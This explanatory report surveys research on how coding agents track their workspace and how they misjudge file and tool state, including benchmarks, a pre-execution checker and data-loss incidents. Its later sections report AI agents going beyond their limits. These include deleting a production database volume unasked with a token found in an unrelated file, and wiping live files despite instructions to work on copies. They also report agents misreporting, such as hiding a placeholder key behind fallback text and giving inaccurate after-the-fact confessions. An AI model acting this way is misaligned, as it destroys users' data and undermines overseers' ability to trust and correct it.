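The model also has to use what it finds. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its reasoning. When the user guessed 42, it replied "lower", although the number was in its context.

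An agent also has to predict what code will do, because it can't look up a state that doesn't exist yet. It needs these predictions to choose between two ways of writing a function or to judge whether a script is safe to run.

### A model trained on running programs

Most training on code treats it like any other text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) argue in *CWM* that this teaches a model what code looks like but not enough about what the code does. They therefore also trained their Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight transformer with 32 billion parameters, on records of running programs.

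To make these records, called execution traces, the team ran Python functions and saved the local variables before and after each line. If a function in the tide program began with `hours` at 14 and ran `hours = hours + 1`, the trace would contain the old value, the line and the new value, 15. A short mark stands for every variable that stayed the same. CWM learned to predict the next line Python would execute and the values that would follow.

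The team traced more than 120 million functions on inputs generated both randomly and by another language model. They added traces of programming-contest solutions and of unit tests from real repositories. The traces leave out global variables and external side effects, such as changes to files, so a model trained on them mainly learns how local variables change.

For the wider workspace, the team collected 3 million trajectories in which an agent tried to repair software with shell commands and edits. Slightly more than half the tasks came from real bug reports. The team created the rest by breaking working code, for example by swapping two variables or deleting an import. They kept the failed attempts and trained CWM to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's replies. The taxi networks trained only on efficient routes never saw mistakes like these during training.

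CWM did well for its size on the coding tests of 2025, but those scores can't show how much the traces contributed. Other researchers have found mixed results from training on traces, and in one case the training made models worse at reasoning about code.

### Where the simulated runs go wrong

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) gave the model CWM short Python programs with their inputs and had it write out each program's execution trace and final output. CWM could not run the programs, so it had to simulate them. It was right on 85.0% of 800 programs from the benchmark CruxEval-O and 91.4% of 723 cases from HumanEval.

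Some failures happened only because CWM ran out of tokens. It writes an entry for every executed line, so a three-line loop that repeats 200 times produces about 600 entries. Rahmani set a limit of 8,000 tokens. Few programs exceeded it, but on HumanEval they made up nearly half of all failures (4.1% of cases exceeded the limit, and 4.5% had a wrong answer).

Text strings accounted for 73% of the errors on CruxEval-O but only 46% of the outputs. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With five nested functions on non-string data, such as numbers and lists, CWM was right in all 70 trials. With string functions, it was right 95% of the time on single functions, 75% at two levels of nesting and 25% at five. If errors at each level were independent, its accuracy on single functions would give about 79% at five levels.

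Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, because the same characters can form different tokens in different places. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized form of `a-.-.b`, and CWM made a mistake when asked to split that string at the separator. This explanation fits the errors, but a proper test would compare CWM with a similar model that takes single characters as input.

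To test long runs, Rahmani used the S₅ problem, written as Python lines that rearrange five variables. CWM and GPT-5 both got worse as the number of lines grew from 8 to 128, and CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64. CWM's errors usually began when it wrote a line that was not the next line of the program, rather than when it lost track of the values. It then applied the wrong line correctly, which made every later state wrong.

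Rahmani then supplied the correct line at each step, so CWM only had to work out the new values. Its accuracy after 128 steps was 90%, which corresponds to less than one error per thousand updates. The TC⁰ limit is no obstacle here, because CWM writes the full state after every line. Most of the failures came from looking up the wrong next line among many similar ones. These are copying errors, though Rahmani calls them "action hallucination". Unlike an agent, which chooses its own next command, CWM had no decision to make.

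### Predicting what a Scratch program will do

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on a similar task in Scratch, a visual programming language in which people build games and animations from blocks. Scratch projects can be replayed with exactly the same result, so Lin and Zhang could check every prediction by running the program again.

Any single action leaves most of a program's state unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a game has 496 recorded values, such as positions and scores, and pressing the right arrow key changes six. A model that predicted no change would get 98.8% of the values right. The main score therefore considers only changes. A prediction earns credit if it names a value that changed and gives its correct new value, and missed or invented changes lower the score.

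The seven models were Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. When they received the current state and the action but not the program, they scored between 0% and 30%, partly because they had to guess the hidden rules. With the full program in the prompt, they scored between 41.9% and 55.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest. Replaying the program scores 100%, which is 44.6 points more than the best model.

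This figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 test items, but all seven models scored far below 100%. They overlooked or invented changes more often than they miscalculated a change they had correctly identified, which they seldom did. Overlooking or inventing a change may be the worse kind of error for a programmer, because nobody checks for a side effect that wasn't predicted.

The models in this comparison could not run the programs. A coding agent usually can run code, and with the Scratch software it would score 100% by replaying the project. The gap therefore measures what an agent risks by predicting a result when it could have run the code.

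Lin and Zhang also asked the models for the state after 2 to 20 actions, with no information about the states in between. From the shortest runs to the longest, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on the full state and by 14.2 points on the hidden state, which includes variables and lists that don't appear on the screen. After 20 actions, the models got between 76% and 88% of the hidden values right.

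The comparison partly reflects the scoring, because the full state includes many values that never change, and these keep its score high however badly a model tracks the rest. The benchmark's standard condition also hides the program from the model, so some of the decline may come from not knowing the rules. But an agent that checks only what a program displays could miss errors in the variables behind it, just as the full-state score can obscure them.

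### Does the plan fail after the state is lost?

When an agent issues a command its workspace doesn't allow, it may have planned badly, or it may have planned sensibly from an outdated picture of the workspace. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tried to distinguish these two causes by recording an agent's estimate of the state at every step. They built three simulated environments. In the first, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the second, it uses keys and switches to navigate through locked doors. In the third, it calls tools that need the results of earlier calls.

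Each step used three calls to a language model. A planner read a written record of the state and chose an action, an updater revised the record after seeing the result, and a third call checked the action but could not change it. Song and Cai varied how many things the agent had to track and how strongly those things depended on one another. The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, with 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each of 16 combinations.

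In the object-moving environment, Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan showed its success rate dropping at about 14. The same procedure found the drop at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. Song and Cai write that stronger models can track more things before the drop, but GPT-4o mini did better than the larger GPT-4o. All four models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

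They interpret the sharp drop as a sign that the record of the state has a limited capacity, because they expect accumulating errors alone to produce a gradual decline. This inference is weak, because a small change in accuracy per step can cause a sharp drop in success even without a capacity limit. If all 40 steps of a task have to be right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 67% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy succeeds 13% of the time.

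The order of events is more informative. Song and Cai compared when the state was lost with when the first invalid action occurred, meaning the first action that the true state did not allow. They counted the state as lost once the record's average agreement with the true state, over a short run of steps, fell below one half. In failed runs near the boundary, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini lost the state first in 71% to 78% of cases. Both events happened at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. The record was still 79% to 88% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, but was below 50% by the time of the action.

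In these agents, then, planning usually failed after the agent lost track of the state. But the design makes this order likely, because the planner relied on the written record, and even a perfect planner would choose invalid actions from a false record. The order also doesn't show how many of the failures a correct record would have prevented. To find out, Song and Cai would have had to give the planner the true state at every step and count the remaining failures.

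Rahmani's result seems to conflict with Song and Cai's, since CWM's actions went wrong before its states did. But CWM copied its actions from a program, and its states followed from them by fixed rules, whereas Song and Cai's agents had to choose their actions and interpret the results. A coding agent's work is closer to theirs, though it can usually print the relevant part of its workspace before it acts. If its record becomes false a median of two steps before the first invalid command, a check at every step would often expose the error in time.

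## False beliefs about the files and tools at hand

An agent that can reread its files doesn't have to work out the effect of every change, but it still has to interpret the terminal's output correctly and notice what the output doesn't show. Researchers can test this by stopping a recorded session and asking a model about the workspace, or by counting agents' commands that are based on false assumptions.

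### Questions about a terminal session

Liu and colleagues took the first approach in their benchmark *HalluWorld*, from May 2026. In one of its sessions, an agent is trying to compile a program on Linux. The compiler stops because the file `stdafx.h` asks for `windows.h`, which it can't find. The agent deletes the request from a different file, `stdafx.cpp`, and gets the same error. A few commands later it repeats the same edit and gets the same error again. A model that reads this record has to answer questions such as what would have happened to the error if the agent had edited `stdafx.h` instead. (It would have disappeared.)

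The terminal sessions are one of three settings. The second is a gridworld, a simple computer game in which a character moves between squares and deals with keys, doors, fire and floods. The third is chess. The benchmark has 839 questions about the gridworld, 350 about chess and 529 about terminal sessions, of five kinds:

- Perceptual questions ask about something the current observation shows.
- Memory questions require tracking a value through several earlier observations.
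- Causal questions ask what an action would lead to, or what caused a result.
- Uncertainty questions test whether a model recognizes the limits of the evidence. Chess has none, because the board always settles the answer.
- Compound questions require combining evidence from several places.

For the terminal setting, Liu and colleagues had an agent running GPT-4o mini attempt 110 software tasks, such as building a Linux kernel. They chose an old, weak model so that its 132 trajectories would be long and messy. A separate program recorded every command, its output and snapshots of the files. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions and answers from these records, and the researchers kept those it rated fully answerable and difficult. Each tested model read up to 60,000 characters of a session and answered in a fixed format, and a program compared its answers with the answer key.

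The table shows the share of wrong answers for some of the 13 models. The first four reasoned before answering.

| Model | All questions | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Compound | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.8% | 18.1% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 36.5% |
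| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 39.6% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 could find almost any fact in a long and confusing record. The rates imply that 24 of its 31 errors, and 41 of Claude Opus 4.6's 83, were on uncertainty questions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that even the best models invent an answer about a quarter of the time when the right one is "cannot determine". Their own examples suggest that some of these errors may be of other kinds. In one session, an agent wrote a script to fine-tune a language model and ended up with a file of saved weights. The uncertainty question is whether those weights contain anything learned from the training data. The script only counted the training examples and then saved the weights without any training. The evidence therefore settles the question, and the answer key has "contradicted". So the errors on uncertainty questions may include cases where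 a model overlooked a refutation or was too cautious, as well as cases where it overclaimed. Any of these could mislead a programmer, who might take the saved file as proof that the training had worked.

In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of the uncertainty questions wrong. A room that nobody has entered is obviously unknown, but 50,000 characters of terminal output will usually contain something that seems relevant to the question.

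The terminal rates are only a rough guide to current agents. Both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 now have successors, and a current agent would probably leave a tidier record than GPT-4o mini did. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, the answers and the ratings, so if it misread a session, the error could have ended up in the answer key. The reasoning models were also allowed up to 16,384 output tokens and the others only 256, a difference that Liu and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

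The tested models couldn't run any commands either. When a working agent's answer is "cannot determine", it usually has a reason to run another command, which may provide the answer. An overconfident answer is worse in practice than the error rate suggests, because an agent that thinks it already knows has no reason to check.

### When reasoning and written notices mislead

The hardest gridworld questions were the causal ones, which asked about consequences. On one level, water floods another row of squares at every step, and the model has to predict which squares will still be passable later. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of the causal questions wrong and Opus 4.6 got 20.1%, although both had overall error rates of 6% or less.

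More reasoning made the Claude models worse at these questions. Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% without extended reasoning to 24.0% with medium reasoning and 27.1% with maximum reasoning. Opus 4.6's rose from 20.1% to 25.2% with medium reasoning. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state.

More reasoning reduced errors in some settings but not others. GPT-5.5's error rate on causal questions in the gridworld stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% however much it reasoned. In the terminal setting, maximum reasoning cut Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions from 10.4% to 4.7%. In chess, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%, though it also came with a much larger token allowance. One possible reason is that models know the rules of chess and Linux well but can reason carefully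 from a wrong rule in the gridworld, which has rules of its own, such as gates that lock again when an object leaves a pressure plate.

Some gridworld levels contain written notices, which can be accurate, outdated or false. Under the benchmark's rules, direct observation takes precedence over the notices. On one level, a river carries objects downstream while a notice board still lists their starting positions, and some models relied on the board for their answers. After nine steps, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 22.9% of the questions and Opus 4.6 on 5.0%. The README in the `tidetable` repository was out of date in the same way.

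Liu and colleagues also claim that models consistently trust written text over observation, and that even an accurate notice can do harm. In their example, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time on a level with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without one. But of the 15 models and reasoning settings they tested on this level, eight did better with the accurate board, five did worse and two did the same. Opus 4.6 was also wrong less often, 35.0% of the time, when the board in the same layout was false. Written notices clearly mislead some models on some levels, but a general preference for text would have produced more consistent results.

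The form of the observation mattered too. On a level about directions, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the scene came as a grid of characters instead of a list of objects. A harness has to make similar choices about how to present a folder or an error message. Taking part in the task seemed to help somewhat. Five of 12 models made significantly fewer errors when the questions came during an ongoing exchange of moves and observations than when they saw the same states without it, and none made significantly more. (Another model chose the moves.)

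### A definition for commands

A false belief about a workspace starts to cost something when the agent acts on it. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define a hallucinated tool call in terms of the conditions that a command needs. Let *s* be the state of the workspace and harness just before the command, and *a* the proposed command. The set φ(*a*) contains everything that *a* assumes to be true, and the function ψ(*p*, *s*) checks whether a single condition *p* holds in state *s*. The violated conditions are then

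*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) such that ψ(*p*, *s*) = false},

and the command is a hallucinated tool call if this set is not empty.

Suppose the `tidetable` agent wants to test its change with a short script, `check.py`. The script imports `format_times` from `tides.report` and then opens `config/settings.toml`. The command `python check.py` assumes at least four things:

| Condition | Does it hold? |
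|---|---|
| `check.py` exists | Yes |
| Python can import `tides.report` | Yes |
| `tides.report` defines `format_times` | No, the function is called `format_time` |
| `config/settings.toml` exists | No, the settings file is in the top folder |

*H* therefore has two members. Python would stop at the failed import and report only the first, so the agent would discover the wrong path on its next attempt. *H* also depends on the state, so if the agent had first created `config/settings.toml`, the last condition would hold and *H* would have one member.

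The formal definition concerns what a command needs, which may differ from what the agent assumes. For example, an agent might sensibly run `import numpy` just to check whether the package is installed. If the package is missing, the definition counts the command as hallucinated. Some hallucinated tool calls may therefore involve no false belief.

The definition can also miss a false belief that an agent writes into a file. When the `tidetable` agent added `settings["timezone"]` to `report.py`, the edit required only that `report.py` and the text to be replaced exist. Both did, so *H* was empty.

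### Nearly ten thousand bad calls

Shan and colleagues counted hallucinated calls in a public collection of 80,036 runs of agents trying to fix real problems in Python projects. *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* describes the collection, which was made by the company Nebius. The agents ran on various open-weight models, in later rounds mostly Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which Nebius had fine-tuned on earlier runs. These models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 19.2% of a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

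For each problem, Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run. They searched these 4,398 runs for commands that had produced an error or that the harness's file editor had rejected. Two researchers compared each of these commands with the state of the workspace when it was issued, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or 7.9%, were hallucinated. The two middle rows of the table are derived from their counts.

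| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Average number of calls per run | 30 | 16 |
| Hallucinated calls as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Average number of hallucinated calls in affected runs | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Mistakes about files and folders made up 43.3% of the hallucinated calls, and most of these were editor commands with a path that didn't exist. Another 41.9% were mistakes about Python's namespace, meaning the modules, functions and other names that code can use. One agent tried to import `textual.src` in a project whose folder was `src/textual`. Another tried to import `env` from a module where the name was `Env`.

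Nearly all the rest, 14.7%, were misuses of the harness's tools. For example, an agent trying to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file might type `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`, but the tool reads the argument after the search term as a file name and looks for a file called `100`. Most of these misuses came from just 101 runs, so a few agents evidently kept repeating them.

Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with a failed command and had an identifiable target, such as a module or a path. In 69.7% of them, the agent eventually ran a corrected version of the command, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3%, the agent never retried. It went on for a median of 18 more steps, and the run eventually failed. These figures don't show how many of the runs failed because of the abandoned command, since the agent may have had another way to find out what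 it needed.

### Do bad calls make runs fail?

Runs with a hallucinated call failed more often, but this may be partly because failed runs were almost twice as long, which gave the agents more chances to make a bad call. The difference per call was much smaller, with 8.2% of calls hallucinated in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. The extra length may itself be a result of failure, because an agent that can't find the solution keeps trying.

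Hard problems could also cause both the bad calls and the failure. Shan and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that the pattern holds among problems with both a failed and a successful run. But two attempts at the same problem can still differ in how well they start. According to Nebius, the agent opened at least one of the files that needed changing in 83% of successful runs in the full collection, but only 40% of failed ones. An agent searching in the wrong part of a project is likely both to guess paths that don't exist and to fail, even if the wrong guesses do no harm.

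A better test would remove the hallucinated calls and change nothing else. Shan and colleagues came close to this when they tested a remedy.

### Checking a command before it runs

The proposed remedy, StateMirror, is a program that sits in the harness between the model and the workspace. It takes each command, along with the source of any Python script the command would run, and extracts the conditions that must hold. It then checks each condition against the workspace without running the command or changing anything. If the command contains `from dvc import DVC`, for instance, StateMirror checks that the package `dvc` exists and then that the package defines or passes on the name `DVC`. If a condition is false, StateMirror warns the agent and identifies the condition. If it can't decide, it lets the command through. Checks use no language model and take a median of 1.5 milliseconds.

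Shan and colleagues tested the detector on 2,508 calls from the failed runs of four different agent systems. Human experts had labelled 1,401 of the calls as hallucinated. StateMirror flagged 1,075 calls, and 1,011 of those were hallucinated, so its precision (the share of warnings that were right) was 94.0%. Its recall, the share of hallucinated calls that it caught, was 72.2%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score,

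F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.817. Most of the calls it missed depended on conditions that it had failed to extract, such as a file name inside the arguments of a library function.

Qwen3.7 Plus, the best of three language models on the same task, had an F1 score of 0.604. The language models were given only a summary of the project and couldn't look anything up, which weakens the comparison. A crude rule that flagged every call with any extractable condition scored 0.728, which was possible because 56% of the calls in the test were hallucinated.

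In a live trial on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and issued 50 warnings, 46 of which were followed by an immediate failure. This suggests that false warnings don't outnumber true ones in real use, which could happen even with a low rate of false alarms because most commands are fine. StateMirror flagged 1.3% of the calls, whereas people had found hallucinations in 7.9% of the calls in the older runs. The tasks and counting methods differ, but even if StateMirror missed half of the hallucinated calls, the rate in the trial would be under 3%.

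In a controlled test with 100 hallucinated calls, agents given the warnings replaced 95 with a call that no longer had the problem. In four of the five failures, the agent swapped the missing name for a similar one that the package didn't have either.

The most informative experiment used 475 runs with Qwen3.8-27B. StateMirror found a hallucinated call worth blocking in 79 of them. Shan and colleagues replayed each of these 79 runs up to the bad call, then let the agent continue while StateMirror blocked such calls. The table compares the averages with those of the original runs.

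| | Warnings only recorded | Bad calls blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 | −11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | None |

Blocking the bad calls saved time and money but didn't lead to more solved tasks. The agents had already solved 61% of the tasks without the blocking, and the unsolved ones evidently had other problems. With only 79 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few. Still, blocking the calls gives better evidence of their effect than comparing failed and successful runs, and the result suggests that for this model, the kind of mistakes StateMirror catches mainly slow the agent down.

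### False assumptions that raise no error

The StateMirror study counts only cases that begin with an error message, so it leaves out every false assumption that the workspace did not immediately expose. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such assumption in simulated office software. An agent had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues, first Mike Chen and then Mark Johnson. Its click to open Johnson's chat failed, and the screen still showed Chen's. The agent assumed that it had switched chats and sent Johnson's message to Chen. The text box existed and the message went out normally, so a check of files, names and tool arguments would have found nothing wrong.

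Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinated actions into those that contradict the task's instructions, the agent's history or what it currently observes. They distinguish these from actions that are merely wrong, such as choosing a button at random in unfamiliar software. To get repeatable measurements, they froze agents' runs at moments when a hallucination was likely and asked each model for the next action. They used another model, o4-mini, to judge the answers.

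When the screen had not changed as expected, GPT-4o hallucinated in 38.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20.5%. These rates are out of date, and they don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary work, because the researchers chose moments that tend to produce them. The judge matched human labels in only 76% of 160 sampled cases. Only one of the six environments, SWE-bench, was devoted to programming, but the chat example has obvious counterparts in code, such as editing a real file that isn't the one the program loads.

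In finished applications, the agent's own code can hide the error. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, two of which they tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had tested the tools by November 2025 and published a list of nine recurring failure patterns in January 2026. The list doesn't report how often each pattern occurred. Some patterns, such as repeated code, are poor design rather than false belief, but others fit the definition of hallucination well. In one case, a database held two identifiers for each ticket in the Jira task tracker, and the agent's code passed the wrong one to the function that updates the ticket. As projects gained files, the agents also lost track of components they should have included in a change.

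Another of DAPLab's examples is a journal app with a button that should summarize the day's entry. The summary comes from an outside service that requires a key. The agent put a placeholder in the code instead of asking the user for a key, so every request to the service failed. But the agent had also written default text to show when a request failed, so the user saw "Today was a good day…" whatever the entry contained. Without that text, the placeholder would have caused a visible error the first time anyone pressed the button.

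## Destructive commands issued on unchecked assumptions

The owner of the journal app could fix the summary button once somebody noticed the placeholder, but files that an agent deletes or overwrites on a false assumption may be unrecoverable. In the worst cases, the agent could have checked the assumption first, and nobody working in the project can undo the damage.

Such a command often runs without an error, because a deletion needs only an existing target and permission to delete it. In that case, StateMirror's checks would let the command through.

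### Error rates and undo

The average loss from a destructive command is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the agent's assumption is false and *L* is the average loss when it is false. Better models lower *p*, and an undo function lowers *L*, which can range from a few minutes of work to a company's entire records.

Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 folders a year and is wrong about 1% of them. Its system keeps deleted folders for a week, and restoring one takes ten minutes, so fixing all ten mistakes takes 100 minutes. Another agent is wrong about only one folder in 1,000, but its system has no undo and that folder holds 500 hours of work, so it loses 300 times as much time despite having a tenth of the error rate.

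If a check always exposes a false assumption, it is worth making whenever the probability that the assumption is wrong, multiplied by the working time that would be lost, is greater than the time the check takes. If a command would erase 500 hours of work when the assumption is wrong, and the check takes five seconds, the agent should check first unless the assumption is wrong less than once in 360,000 times.

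### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on experimental code. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) draws on his own analysis of the incident. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

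The agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder and assumed the command had worked. It had failed, so the folder did not exist. The agent then moved the files to that path one after another.

The Windows command `move app.py project` can do two different things. If `project` is an existing folder, Windows puts `app.py` inside it. If nothing called `project` exists, Windows renames `app.py` to `project`. With three invented files, the sequence would run as follows:

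1. `move app.py project` leaves a file called `project` that contains the program.
2. `move notes.txt project` gives the notes that name and overwrites the program.
3. `move data.csv project` overwrites the notes with the data.

One file remains, with a name that looks like a folder's. According to Gupta's analysis, this is how he lost every file except the last one the agent moved. He also pointed out that the agent never did a "read-after-write" check, which here would have meant listing the new folder before moving anything into it.

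### The wrong cloud volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at the cloud provider Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

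The volume held the production database that customers relied on, but the agent apparently assumed the volume belonged only to staging. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. In nine seconds, the request removed the database and, as far as Crane could see, all the volume's backups.

The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Railway's chief executive told him that Railway had recovered the data. The restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

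*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion request and explains why PocketOS could not reverse it. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab adds that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies off site. PocketOS could not access any of these itself, so for three days the deletion was irreversible in practice. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

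Two other reports from Railway users show how much the outcome of a deletion depends on how it is made. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In May, danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, reported that Railway's own agent had erased a volume. Railway's support bot answered that the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. Railway's agent only prepares destructive changes, which a person then has to approve.

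An undo for deleted volumes can't reverse a command that deletes tables inside a database, because the volume still exists. Another user, docrocket-mad, described losing data to such a command in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply on the forum called this a very different scenario from PocketOS, where the deletion happened at the infrastructure level.

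### Links that looked like folders

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked it to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option data. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required deleting an old test copy, the "mirror", and building a new one.

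The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions that pointed to the developer's live work. A junction looks like a folder in Windows, but opening it shows the files in another folder elsewhere on the computer. Deleting the junction itself does no harm, but deleting its contents deletes the files in the other folder.

The agent evidently tried to guard against dangerous links. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, it wrote a Python script that was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer. But Windows junctions are not symbolic links, so the script went through them as if they were ordinary folders. Python has had a separate test for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`, since version 3.12.

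The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It also deleted most of the project's local Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but no longer had their contents. As Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out, a repository in the same place as the files is not an independent backup. Claude Code's own undo function does not cover files deleted, moved or copied by shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* had no firm information on how many files the developer recovered.

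A month earlier, Claude had deleted 700 GB of the developer Sebastien Guillemot's files, including a week of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which then tested the script's safeguards. The headline attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which normally means that two parts of a program use the same variable name and one overwrites the other's value. If so, the cause was an ordinary coding error, but the agent also ran the test where a mistake could reach real files.

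### What the accounts can support

These incidents are known mainly through accounts from the people who lost data. The evidence is thinnest for the 48,218 deleted files, because the claim comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* presented the deletion as an allegation. For Gemini CLI, AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it calls a purported record of the full session. The PocketOS incident is the best supported, because Railway confirmed the command, the broad token and the lack of an undo even though it had reason to dispute Crane's account.

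Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that all of Railway's tokens gave full control. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but Railway's interface made the broadest one the easiest to create. Among the other companies, Google did not respond to Mashable, according to the Mashable report that techyteacher0 (2025) reposted. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

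In the PocketOS case, the only direct evidence of what the agent believed is a "confession" it wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This may be true, but it is an explanation generated afterward, not a record of why the agent acted. A model can describe its earlier commands accurately because they are in its context, but its reasons are there only if it wrote them down at the time. Otherwise it has to produce a plausible explanation from much the same log that the user can read. A question that presupposes a mistake also makes an apology a likely answer.

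Such an explanation can be wrong. Gemini said in its confession that the `move` commands had sent Gupta's files to an unknown location, but according to his analysis the files had overwritten one another. In the same month, a Replit agent told a user that he could not roll back a deleted database, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reports that the rollback worked.

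The commands are better evidence of what the agents assumed than the confessions are. Moving files into a folder makes sense only if the folder exists, and a script that guards against symbolic links was written to stay inside the folder it was deleting. The `volumeDelete` request is much weaker evidence, because an agent could send it either thinking the volume belonged to staging or never having considered which environment it belonged to.

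These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. The AI Incident Database's entry on Gemini CLI rests on one press report, and its entry on PocketOS (*Railway API*) rests on three. The OECD monitor that published *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also collects cases from the news. These registers don't count deletions that went as intended, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They probably also miss most small losses and mistakes that a backup made harmless.

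### Model fault or infrastructure fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's responsibility for later. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the agent's decision. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Crane as saying that the story is about an industry that connects agents to live systems before making those connections safe, not about "one bad agent or one bad API."

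Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls these disasters tool failures rather than agent failures. He wrote this on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, so he has an interest in that view. Still, antjanlaban's case supports it, because that post doesn't mention an agent, yet the same request, based on a similar mistake, had the same result.

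The infrastructure allowed one request to do so much damage, but it doesn't explain why the agent sent it. Deployment scripts had long used the same API, but a script normally deletes only what its programmer told it to, while an agent works from its own interpretation of a task. Abdelwahab writes mostly about safeguards, but he also says that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging or have a wrong model of the difference.

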